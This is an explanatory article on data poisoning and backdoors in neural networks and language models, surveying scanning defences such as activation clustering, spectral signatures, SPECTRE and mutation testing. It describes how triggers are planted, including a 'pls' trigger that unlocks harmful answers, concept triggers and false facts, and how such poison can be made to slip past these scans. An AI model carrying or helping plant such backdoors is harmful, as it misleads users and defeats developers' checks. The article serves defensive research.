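# Scanning a model's internals for poisoned training data and poisoned concepts

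## How poisoned training data changes a model

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone writes or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the model behaves in a way its developer never intended. An attacker can poison a language model's training data at two stages. Developers first pretrain the model on text from the public web, which almost anyone can add to. They then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a much smaller set of worked examples, some of which come from outside contractors. The best-studied result of poisoning is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger.

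The idea predates today's language models. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang et al., 2020), a survey of the early work, traces it to BadNets, an attack on image classifiers. The attacker stamps a small pattern, such as a black square in one corner, on some of the training images and changes their labels to "0". The trained classifier still classifies clean images correctly, but it labels any image with the square as "0".

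A scan scores each training example, or each candidate trigger or concept, by how suspicious it is. Scanning a model's internals means computing that score from the numbers inside the network, to try to detect poisoning that isn't apparent from the training text or the model's answers.

### One case from start to finish

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model on 3,000 examples. Of these, 1,500 are everyday instructions with good answers, and 1,200 are harmful requests, each followed by a refusal. An attacker supplied the other 300, which are harmful requests with the word "pls" added, each followed by a full and helpful answer. These numbers are invented, but *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used this method, among others, to build a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models.

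The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, here 300 in 3,000, or 10%. Hughes and colleagues trained most of their models at that rate and some at 1% or 5%. An attacker may need to poison a far smaller share. Souly, Rando and colleagues planted a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters with 250 documents (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

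Training adjusts the model's weights, batch by batch, to make the answer in each example more probable. Of the 3,000 examples, 1,200 show refusals of harmful requests and 300 show compliance with them. Only weights that make the answer depend on "pls" fit both groups, so training drifts towards them. The refusals therefore help the attack, although each is harmless on its own. Hughes and colleagues deliberately included refusals of the same instructions so that only the trigger would distinguish a request the model should refuse from one it should answer.

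Li and colleagues write the attacker's aim for a classifier as a quantity to minimise:

R_s + λ₁·R_b + λ₂·R_p

R_s is the error rate on clean inputs. R_b is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour fails to appear, and R_p is the share of poisoned examples that a person or a program would recognise as poisoned. The two λ's set how much the attacker cares about R_b and R_p. Nearly every study reports the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour, or 1 − R_b.

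Because of the first term, a poisoned model still performs normally on ordinary tests. The strongest refusal backdoor that Hughes and colleagues planted in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had an attack success rate of 64%, but the model complied with 1% of harmful requests without the trigger. Average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of that of a model fine-tuned without the poison. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar-looking but wrong trigger on which the model behaves properly, also stayed high in their tests.

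The developer in the example runs her tests, finds that the model refuses what it should and scores as expected, and releases it. Later, a user asks how to use fraud to make his posts look more popular, adds "pls", and gets instructions. He may be the attacker, or an ordinary user who happened to type "pls".

Attempts to plant a backdoor don't always work well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest refusal backdoor worked 82% of the time, but the model also complied with 23% of harmful requests that had no trigger, which a tester could well notice. A backdoor that makes answers negative in tone worked 83% of the time in a model with 1 billion parameters but only 8% in one with 70 billion. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also set off the behaviour. This is in tension with the high near-trigger accuracy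 in Souly and colleagues' models. A trigger's precision presumably depends on how the attacker builds the training set.

### What changes inside the model

A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the total. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, call the result the neuron's activation value. More loosely, activations are the numbers a layer produces while processing an input. A layer's activations, written as one vector, form its representation of the input. A language model has one such vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. Each token's vector can draw only on the text up to that token, so researchers often read the vector at the last token, which draws on the whole prompt.

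A direction is a line in this space along which some concept or behaviour varies. One could find a refusal direction for the poisoned chat model by subtracting the average representation of requests it answers from the average representation of requests it refuses. The dot product of a new prompt's representation with that direction then measures how strongly the prompt engages refusal. In the running example, a harmful request should score high, but low if "pls" is added. Experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat give this some support. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that adding the trigger moved a harmful prompt's representation towards those of harmless prompts and away from that of the same prompt without the trigger.

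That picture is probably too simple to build a scan on. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of Gaperon-8B, a French-English model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining for research. Three Latin words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French 98.9% of the time. The model has 32 layers, and a representation at each layer consists of 4,096 numbers. The researchers trained a probe at every layer, a small classifier that guesses from the representation whether the text is French or English. They then followed triggered prompts through the network.

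Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered the trigger's pieces into the last token position. This agrees with *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which found that the trigger's representation forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through a model. The signal then passed to the final layer, which turned it into French words. For much of the way, and most clearly in layers 17 to 26, the probes put the chance of French near zero. Yet the signal was still present, because the switch to French disappeared when the researchers corrupted that one position at any layer. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal runs at right angles to the natural French direction. They add that this direction is poorly defined in the layers concerned, so the corruption experiments are the firmer evidence. In either case, a scan that monitors the direction of a feared behaviour may detect nothing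 until the last layer.

A direction in a model's activations that reliably detects a trigger may not cause the triggered behaviour, so turning it off may not remove that behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) analysed Gaperon models with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Some of these directions identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But when the researchers turned off good detectors in the attention and feed-forward parts of the network, the model usually still switched language. Directions in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, gave them much more control. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, turning off a selected group cut the rate of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points. However, the researchers chose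 their directions using a trigger they already knew, and a defender seldom has that information.

### Three kinds of corruption

The "pls" case is a backdoor with a fixed trigger. Someone reading the data can catch it if the trigger is clumsy enough, such as the meaningless word "cf" dropped into a film review. But a trigger can also be a phrase that doesn't stand out, such as "with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend" at the end of a review. Both examples appear in *BDMMT* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2023), a study of poisoned text classifiers.

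A careful reader might still object to the answer, since a helpful reply to a harmful request looks wrong in any context. Attackers can avoid this problem too, at least in classification, by using correctly labeled examples. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses "clean label" for poison that must pass a human check that the label is correct. Li and colleagues describe how it works on images. The attacker takes pictures that already belong to the target class, so their labels are correct, then blurs the features a network would normally rely on and adds the trigger. The network then relies on the trigger instead.

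Testing a model's outputs won't reveal the poisoning unless the tester types the trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token phrases, and evaluation prompts written in full sentences may never include even a common abbreviation like "pls".

A concept trigger is a subject or meaning rather than a fixed string. In one of Hughes and colleagues' attacks, the poisoned examples are questions that involve a famous person, paired with answers that disparage him, and the model learns to disparage him whenever he comes up. Each example looks unremarkable to someone reading the data, because the web has plenty of unflattering remarks about celebrities. Only the shared slant of several hundred examples is odd. A text search may also fail, because the phrase that sets off a concept trigger need not occur in the data. In another of their attacks, the training prompts contained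 variants such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", and the researchers then triggered the backdoor with "Joe Biden". Output tests reveal the slant only if the tester thinks to ask about that person and compares the tone with what the model writes about others.

An implanted false fact needs no trigger. For example, a few hundred training documents might mention in passing that a certain medicine is safe to take with alcohol when it is not. The model would learn this claim like any other and repeat it to anyone who asked. Someone reading the documents would catch the error only if they knew the pharmacology. A tester would catch it only by asking that specific question and knowing the right answer, and a general knowledge benchmark is unlikely to include it. Attack success rate has no natural meaning here because there are no triggered inputs to count. The closest equivalent is how often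 the model asserts the claim when the subject comes up.

### What a defender may hold

The developer in the running example still has her 3,000 training examples, which puts her in the best position a defender can have. She can score every example, delete the suspicious ones and retrain, or trace a bad answer back to the examples that caused it. Li and colleagues describe a defender in this position as someone who adopts a third party's dataset but controls everything else. Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't do this, because the publisher may not have released the data, or a malicious insider may have deleted the poisoned part.

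Someone who downloads a model has its weights, so she can read its activations, alter copies of it and see what changes, or use gradients to search for inputs that bring out a behaviour. A customer who reaches the model only through a paid interface can only send prompts and read the replies.

A trusted set is a small body of data that the defender knows to be clean. It shows what normal activations look like and lets the defender estimate a scan's false-positive rate, the share of clean examples that it wrongly flags. Wei and colleagues also added their own triggers to some of their clean samples and trained the suspect model on the result. This gave them examples they knew were poisoned, which they could use to train a detector.

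Much depends on having a clean reference model, from the same family but without the poison, for comparison. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by up to 10%, and they suggest that a defender could watch for such shifts. But they measured the shift against a matched model fine-tuned on the same data minus the poison. A defender without a matched model would not know what the score should have been.

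To know what to count, a defender needs a specific behaviour in mind, not just a general worry about the model. For example, if she worries that the model no longer refuses requests it should refuse, she can try candidate triggers and count the refusals under each.

Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a defender to have a trusted dataset, a reference model or hints about the trigger. They assume the defender has only the model's weights and knows which behaviour it is worried about. That seems about right for an outside auditor, but it is too pessimistic for a laboratory checking its own fine-tuning data, because the laboratory has the training examples and probably the model from before fine-tuning.

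### Where the word "mutation" comes from

The closest established term to "mutation scanning" is model mutation testing, which researchers borrowed from software engineering. In software engineering, a programmer checks a set of tests by deliberately damaging the program, for instance by changing a plus sign to a minus. Each damaged copy is called a mutant. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails on it, and the share of mutants killed measures how good the tests are.

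Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, applied this to neural networks, whose behaviour comes more from data and training than from lines of code. Their purpose was still to grade test data. They defined eight changes to the training data or the training program, such as duplicating examples, falsifying labels or removing a layer, and eight more to the finished model. *DeepMetis* (2021) notes that changes to a finished model tend to take less computation because they need no retraining.

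The same year, researchers began using mutants to catch suspicious inputs as well as to grade tests. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (2018) runs a single input through many mutants and counts how often the label changes. The label changes unusually often for inputs subtly altered to fool an unpoisoned model. For backdoors, the pattern is reversed. *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (2020) relies on triggered inputs keeping their label even when the model is damaged heavily enough to change the labels of most clean inputs. Wei and colleagues later applied the same contrast to language models.

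A mutant is a copy of a model with some of its weights or neurons altered at random. From here on, "mutation" has a wider meaning, close to Ma and colleagues' original one. It is any deliberate change to the weights, the training process or the training set, made to see which examples it affects.

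## Finding poisoned examples as outliers among a model's activations

A defender who still has the training data can train a model on all of it, poison included, and then look for examples that the model represents differently from the rest, in the hope that these are the poisoned ones. Researchers published the two standard methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures, in 2018 and tested them mostly on small image classifiers. Both did very well in those tests. Results on language models are fewer and mostly worse.

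### Two groups under one label

Suppose an attacker sticks notes on some stop signs, photographs them and labels the pictures as speed limits. A classifier trained on these pictures labels both real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a note as speed limits. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argued in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that the network does this for different reasons. It detects the features of a speed limit in a real sign, but the features of a stop sign together with the note in a poisoned one, so the activations should differ even though the label is the same. Separability means that, within one label, the clean and poisoned examples form two distinct groups in the representation.

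These two groups should be further apart than, say, 30 mph and 50 mph signs. Chen and colleagues point out that a model with a successful backdoor can still tell ordinary stop signs from ordinary speed limit signs, so its representation has to keep them apart. Training doesn't require it to separate different signs that share a label. This reasoning assumes that the poison comes from another class and carries a wrong label. It doesn't obviously cover clean-label poison, and attackers have since designed poison to avoid forming a separate group.

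A more exact definition comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. Let D be the distribution of clean representations under one label and W the distribution of poisoned ones. The defender sees a mixture F in which a share ε is poisoned. Let μ_F be the mean of the mixture and v the direction along which it varies most. D and W are ε-spectrally separable if there is some distance t such that

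- less than a share ε of the clean examples lie further than t from μ_F along v, and
- less than a share ε of the poisoned examples lie closer than t.

A defender who removes everything beyond t then catches nearly all the poison but may also lose some clean data. At ε = 5%, up to 5% of the clean examples can lie beyond t, and clean examples could make up almost half of what the defender removes.

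### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues first train the network on the suspect data as it stands. They then record the trained network's last hidden layer activations for every training example. Adding earlier layers made detection worse on images of handwritten digits. Finally, they group the activations by label and analyze each group separately.

Distance is a poor way to tell near points from far ones when the points are vectors of many numbers, so the researchers reduced each vector to 10 numbers. They used independent component analysis, which re-expresses data as a combination of statistically independent signals. Six or 14 numbers worked about as well. They then split each label's examples in two with k-means clustering. This algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the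 last two steps until nothing changes.

K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the defender still has to decide whether either one is poisoned. The quickest way is to compare their sizes. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the clusters usually held 85% and 15% of the class, while clean classes split more evenly. The most uneven clean split was 70/30, so the margin for error is small. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026), which applies the method to medical images, treats the smaller cluster as suspicious if it holds at most 35% of the class. That cut-off would have flagged two of the clean digit classes in the 2018 experiments.

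A silhouette score measures how much closer each point is to its own cluster than to the other one. It is high when two clusters describe the data better than one. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less. Seven of the ten poisoned classes scored 0.15 or more, but the other three scored 0.13, 0.10 and 0.09. The class that scored 0.09, a class of warning signs, had the same score when it was clean.

The retraining test gave much clearer results. The defender removes one cluster, trains a new model on everything else, and has the new model classify the removed examples. Since the new model has never learned the trigger, it should classify a stop sign with a note on it as a stop sign. Chen and colleagues divide the number of removed examples that receive the label they had in the training data by the number that receive the most common other label. A ratio below 1 indicates poison. Poisoned clusters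 scored between 0 and 0.13, and clean ones between 3.5 and 315. The test also shows which class the poison came from. However, each suspect cluster requires another training run, which takes little compute for a digit classifier but a lot for a large language model.

The method had three main tests:

- **Handwritten digits (MNIST).** The trigger was a small pattern of inverted pixels in one corner, and the attacker relabelled each digit as the next one up. With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly.
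- **Traffic signs (LISA).** The sticky-note attack poisoned 15% or 33% of the target class, and clustering found all of the poison with no false positives. At 10% or below the researchers couldn't get the backdoor to work.
- **Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes).** The attacker added the signature "-travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. At a 10% poisoning rate, clustering again made no mistakes.

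Clustering the raw digit images without a network sorted only 58.6% of examples correctly at the 10% poisoning rate, so the separation between poisoned and clean examples came mainly from training. At a 33% rate, however, it sorted 90.8% correctly, so a clumsy enough attack is partly visible in the data itself.

A varied class might split into its natural subgroups rather than into clean and poisoned examples. To test this, the researchers merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. Clustering still sorted 99.9% of the examples correctly. In the film reviews, the smaller cluster contained 479 texts. A person could confirm the attack in a minute or so, because the cluster's most prominent words included the trigger along with "good" and "fun", which are odd in negative reviews.

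These are very good results, but the poison made up at least 10% of the class in all of them.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues also work through one label at a time. Write R(x_i) for the representation of example i and R̄ for the average over all examples with that label. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Train the model on the suspect data and compute R(x_i) for every example.
2. Subtract R̄ from each representation, so that the data are centred on zero.
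3. Find v, the top singular vector of the centred data. This is the direction along which they vary most.
4. Give each example the score τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain from scratch.

The defender must set an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the procedure removes 1.5 times that number from every class, including classes the attacker didn't poison. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. If an attacker adds 250 poisoned images to one class and the defender sets the limit at exactly 250, the procedure removes 375 images from each class, or 3,750 in all. At least 3,500 of these are clean, a false-positive rate of at least 7%. The removals had little effect on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on clean images stayed between about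 92% and 93%.

The theory behind the method is a lemma about how far apart the two groups must be. Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and let Δ be the difference between their means. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then the groups are ε-spectrally separable. The 6 applies to idealised distributions. For an actual training set the paper proves a version with 10 in its place, which also needs a large enough sample and holds with probability at least 0.9. Tran and colleagues didn't try to find the best constants. The important part is the ε in the denominator: the rarer the poison, the further it must lie from the clean data before the guarantee applies.

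Mixing clean and poisoned examples with different means adds a variance of ε(1−ε)·‖Δ‖² along the line between those means, where ε is the poisoned fraction and Δ is the shift from one mean to the other. If both groups have a variance of 1 in every direction and Δ has length 10, a 5% poisoning rate adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75. The total variance along the shift is then 5.75, compared with 1 in every other direction, so v points along the shift. At a rate of 0.1%, the shift adds only 0.10, for a total of 1.10.

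Nobody would detect that variance in a real class of images. With 5,000 examples and 4,096 numbers in each representation, sampling noise alone would raise the measured variance in some direction to about 3.6, by a standard result on random matrices. The poisoned examples are still ten standard deviations from the clean ones, so a defender who knew which direction to look in could pick them out easily, but she can no longer use the variance to find that direction.

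The lemma's condition is also stricter than necessary. When 5% of the examples are poisoned, it requires a squared shift of 120, which the shift in this example narrowly misses even though the method would work. At 0.1%, the squared shift has to be 6,000, a length of about 77. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed would be 0.025% of a set of one million, and the required length is then about 155. Pretraining sets are usually much larger, so 250 documents would need an even longer shift.

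The method removed the backdoors on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues used a single pixel or a small X or L shape as the trigger, and added poisoned images equal in number to 5% or 10% of the target class. At 10%, the attacks had success rates of about 90% or more on undefended models, and the removal step left at most seven of the 500 poisoned images.

Results varied more among the 5% attacks. The weakest, aimed at the "bird" class, had a success rate of 74.2%, and 57 of its 250 poisoned images survived. Attacks with success rates of 83.3%, 88.8% and 89.8% left 24, 10 and 7 poisoned images, and those with rates of 97% or more left at most one. It seems that the better a model learns a trigger, the more clearly the poison stands out in its representation. Even in the "bird" case, the retrained model gave the target label to only 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a model trained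 without poison, presumably because 57 poisoned images were too few to plant the backdoor again.

Since the method relies on clean examples being similar to one another, Tran and colleagues also tested it on a mixed class. They merged cats and dogs into "pets" and added pictures of cars with a trigger. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. When they instead labelled poisoned pets as cars, up to six poisoned images remained, but the attack success rate after retraining was never above 0.3%.

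### Whitening the data first

Real representations vary more in some directions than in others, unlike the clean data assumed in the calculation above. Pictures of deer might vary a great deal with the background and very little along the direction that separates them from poisoned trucks. Suppose the clean variance is 25 along the background direction and 1 along the separating direction. At a 5% poisoning rate and a shift of 10, the poison raises the variance along the separating direction to only 5.75. The background is still the direction of greatest variance, so the scores from spectral signatures flag deer with unusual backgrounds.

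In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that this happens often on CIFAR-10. They labelled trucks as deer and compared three defences by the attack success rate after retraining. In the three-pixel attack below, each third of the poisoned examples carries a different pixel, which spreads the signal over several directions. The attacker later uses all three pixels at once. The wave attack adds a faint striped pattern to the whole image.

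| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Wave | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |

With 125 poisoned images, both of the older defences made the attack stronger. They removed clean deer images and left most of the poisoned ones, so the poisoning rate went up.

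The second row is hard to reconcile with the earlier success of spectral signatures at the same 5% rate. Both tests used the same dataset, type of network and share of images removed, but the trigger and the pair of classes differed, and perhaps the layer did too. Such details can apparently decide whether the method works, and a defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger or classes. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also names the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as a case where clean and poisoned representations don't separate well.

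SPECTRE addresses this by whitening the data, which means rescaling it so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction. In the deer example, the background variance falls from 25 to 1 while the variance along the shift stays at 5.75, so the direction of greatest variance now points toward the poisoned examples.

But the defender has no clean data from which to measure the clean variance. If she measures it on all the data, she gets 5.75 along the shift, and dividing by that leaves a variance of 1 in every direction, which erases the signal. Hayase and colleagues instead use a robust estimator, which computes the mean and covariance in a way that a small share of bad points can barely affect. In one test with 125 poisoned images, robust whitening removed 124 of them, while whitening with the ordinary covariance removed none.

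The number of examples needed for robust estimation grows with the square of the number of dimensions, and 5,000 images are far too few for 4,096 dimensions. SPECTRE therefore first projects the data onto the k directions of greatest variance. If k is too small, these may not include the direction that separates the poison, and if k is too large, the estimate becomes unreliable. No single value of k worked in every case. In the worst case, SPECTRE removed none of the poison with k fixed at 20 and 4% with k fixed at 100. An automatic rule that tries many values and keeps the one with the highest average outlier score removed at least 87% of the poison in every case and 98% on average.

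The last step is to score the whitened examples. One could use each example's squared length, which works when the poison is spread over many directions, or its squared projection onto the top direction, as spectral signatures do. Hayase and colleagues found that either choice can fail. Their score for a whitened example h is

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

Here Σ is the covariance of all the whitened data, ‖Σ‖ is its largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. I is the identity matrix, which Σ would equal if all the data were clean. The matrix Q gives more weight to directions with excess variance. At α = 0 the score is the squared length divided by k, and as α grows it approaches the squared projection onto the top direction. The paper uses α = 4 throughout.

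Hayase and colleagues also tested SPECTRE on nine clean-label attacks, and it removed every poisoned image in all nine. Spectral signatures removed every poisoned image in two of the attacks and at most one poisoned image in five others. So clean-label poison can form a separate group, at least in a small image classifier that relies heavily on the trigger.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on an attack that hides a backdoor while someone compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE's scores didn't separate the backdoored samples from the clean ones, and the paper concludes that SPECTRE isn't reliable against this attack.

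Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, found that SPECTRE can also fail gradually over many rounds of training. In federated learning, a central server trains a model on data that stay on many users' devices. When 3% of the users were malicious, SPECTRE filtered out most of their contributions in each round, but a few always got through, and over 12,000 rounds the attack success rate rose towards 100%. Every other defence they tested failed in the same way, but sooner. They propose periodically training a second model from scratch on filtered data, stopping its training early, and using it to check any input that the main model assigns to the target class. The paper also gives the first mathematical justification for robust whitening as a backdoor defence, in a simplified setting.

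### Text without class labels

All of these methods compare examples that share a label. A language model's training examples usually have no labels, and two clean examples may have nothing in common except that both are text. Treating them all as one group greatly increases the variation among clean examples, which can make poisoned ones harder to detect.

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, tried both 2018 methods on models that suggest the next piece of code to a programmer. The attacker plants files in public code repositories to make the model suggest an insecure option, either ECB, an encryption mode that reveals when two blocks of data are identical, or SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections. Some attacks affected every user and others only a chosen repository. One model was based on GPT-2, and the other was Pythia, an older design unrelated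 to the later family of open language models of the same name.

The researchers ran each file through the poisoned model, used the last hidden state to represent the file, and followed the published procedures. They also gave the defender a set of the attacker's own poisoned files for calibration, which is a large advantage. In the table, recall is the share of poisoned files the scan caught.

| Model | Planted suggestion | Scope | Clustering: recall | Clustering: false positives | Spectral: recall | Spectral: false positives |
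|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ECB | everyone | 86.0% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | everyone | 75.0% | 45.0% | 43.0% | 48.8% |
| GPT-2 | ECB | one target | 92.3% | 41.2% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | one target | 73.0% | 42.9% | 57.0% | 57.2% |
| Pythia | ECB | everyone | 100.0% | 87.5% | 39.0% | 54.8% |
| Pythia | SSLv3 | everyone | 100.0% | 33.6% | 98.0% | 20.5% |
| Pythia | ECB | one target | 100.0% | 54.9% | 42.3% | 50.1% |
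| Pythia | SSLv3 | one target | 99.7% | 44.5% | 100.0% | 17.8% |

If a scan flagged files at random, its recall would equal its false-positive rate. Spectral signatures did slightly worse than that in six of the eight tests. Clustering always did better than chance, but it would have discarded at least a third of the clean files. Even the best result in the table, spectral signatures against the targeted SSLv3 attack on Pythia, would mean deleting 178,000 clean files from a corpus of a million.

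More recent tests on code models have been no more encouraging. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) fine-tuned three models on pairs of a task description and a program. The poisoned pairs kept the original description but replaced the safe program with a working, insecure one. Neither method could isolate the poison, and changing the clustering algorithm or the way of reducing dimensions didn't help. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the spectral scan read the part of the model that processes the description, which is the same whether the program is safe or not. There was also no trigger for the model to represent. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) found an extension of spectral signatures ineffective on code models when the poisoning rate was extremely low, as we would expect from the variance calculation.

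Few published studies test these methods on larger language models. In one of them, *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on question-answering data, 10% of which was poisoned. The defences they compared included CUBE, which clusters hidden states much as activation clustering does but needs no class labels. CUBE reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, even when the trigger was a biblical writing style rather than a fixed phrase.

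On WebQA, one of the four datasets, CUBE caught all the poisoned examples but had an F1 score of only about 50%. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned.) This implies that about two in three flagged examples were clean, and that CUBE discarded roughly a fifth of the clean data. Accuracy on that dataset fell by 0.6 to 4.9 percentage points compared with the undefended model.

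The attacks were also rather easy to separate because every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click a malicious link. This shared ending was close to a class label for the poisoned examples, and a search for repeated strings might also have found them.

Zhao and colleagues propose scoring each example separately, so their method doesn't depend on clusters forming. They compute the example's gradient, the change to the weights that would make its answer more probable, and measure how evenly that change is spread over different directions. Poisoned examples tend to have more evenly spread gradients. On WebQA this method also caught all the poisoned examples, but its F1 scores were around 70%, which means that somewhat less than half of the examples it flagged were clean.

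The original scores are easy to compute without labels. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) does so for a retriever, the component that turns a search query into a vector and finds matching documents for a language model. For clustering, it pools all the queries, splits them in two, treats the smaller cluster as suspicious and scores each query by how much closer it lies to that cluster's centre than to the other's. For spectral signatures, it takes the top direction of the whole pool. But the top direction of a mixed pool may well reflect a difference in topic or length, and the smaller cluster may just contain queries on an uncommon subject.

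A defender could also create her own labels. The developer with the 300 "pls" examples could sort her 3,000 training examples into refusals and full answers. The full answers would be 1,500 replies to everyday instructions and the 300 poisoned ones, so one in six would be poisoned, a higher share than in most of the successful image tests. A chat model probably represents the poisoned requests, which are harmful, differently from the everyday ones, but the trigger may blur that difference, as it did in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Sorting also requires some idea of what the attacker wanted. To catch the attack that disparages a celebrity, she would have to group the answers by person and tone, which she would be unlikely to do unless she already suspected that attack.

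## Finding poisoned examples by disturbing the model

Activation clustering and spectral signatures examine a trained model without altering it. A defender can also damage the model on purpose and record which of its answers change. Researchers usually do this with randomly altered copies of the model, called mutants. They hope that a trigger will still produce its planted answer after damage that changes the model's answers to most ordinary inputs.

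### Measuring how far an answer moves

The simplest measure is the label change rate, which *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* defines as the share of mutants that give an input a different label from the original model. If 25 of 500 mutants label a photograph differently from the original, its label change rate is 5%.

Wei and colleagues use a finer measure. Let p(x,m) be the probability that model m gives to its prediction for input x, and let m′ be a mutant of m. The prediction change is |p(x,m) − p(x,m′)|. With 100 mutants, each input has a vector of 100 prediction changes. An input is robust under mutation if most of these changes are small.

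A mutation operator is a rule for what to alter. Wei and colleagues compared five of them on text classifiers built from BERT, an early language model:

- Gaussian fuzzing adds random noise to selected weights.
- Weight shuffling picks a neuron and rearranges its incoming weights, so that 0.8, −0.1 and 0.3 might become 0.3, 0.8 and −0.1.
- Neuron blocking sets a neuron's outgoing weights to zero, so nothing later in the network receives its output.
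- Neuron inversion flips the sign of a neuron's weighted sum before the activation function. If that function replaces negative numbers with zero, an active neuron falls silent and a silent one becomes active.
- Neuron switching makes two neurons in the same layer trade places.

The mutation rate is the share of weights or neurons that the operator alters. The layers that Wei and colleagues mutated contain about 83,000 neurons, so a rate of 5% changes roughly 4,000 of them in each mutant.

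### Two opposite signatures

Adversarial inputs, which someone has subtly altered to fool an unpoisoned model, change label far more often than ordinary ones when the model is disturbed. *Adversarial Sample Detection* tested this with 500 mutated copies of a handwritten-digit classifier, each with 1% of its neurons inverted. On average, the label changed 1.3% of the time for ordinary images and 12% to 51% of the time for adversarial images, depending on the method of attack.

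The usual explanation is that a classifier divides the space of inputs into regions, one for each label, and the attacker looks for the smallest alteration that moves an image across a boundary. The altered image therefore ends up just past the boundary, and a small change to the model can put it back on the original side. Ordinary images that the model misclassified had a label change rate of 15%, so a high rate shows that the model's decision is unstable, whether or not anyone altered the image.

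Backdoored inputs change label less often, probably because the same trigger has to work on nearly every input, including those far from any boundary, so training tends to make its effect large. In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured both signatures in classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. Under light noise, adversarial images changed label most often, while clean and backdoored images rarely did. When they raised the noise setting by a factor of about two to three, most clean images also changed label, but most backdoored ones did not.

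The two searches therefore need different mutants. To find adversarial inputs, the earlier study kept only mutants with at least 90% of the original accuracy. To find backdoored inputs, Jin and colleagues needed mutants that misclassified most clean images, because clean inputs that keep their labels look poisoned, but too much damage also stops the backdoor from working.

Jin and colleagues report an AUC for each test, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The mutation test scored 0.93 on digits, 0.82 on traffic signs and 0.97 on faces with a small square as the trigger. It scored 0.81 when the trigger was a watermark spread across the whole face.

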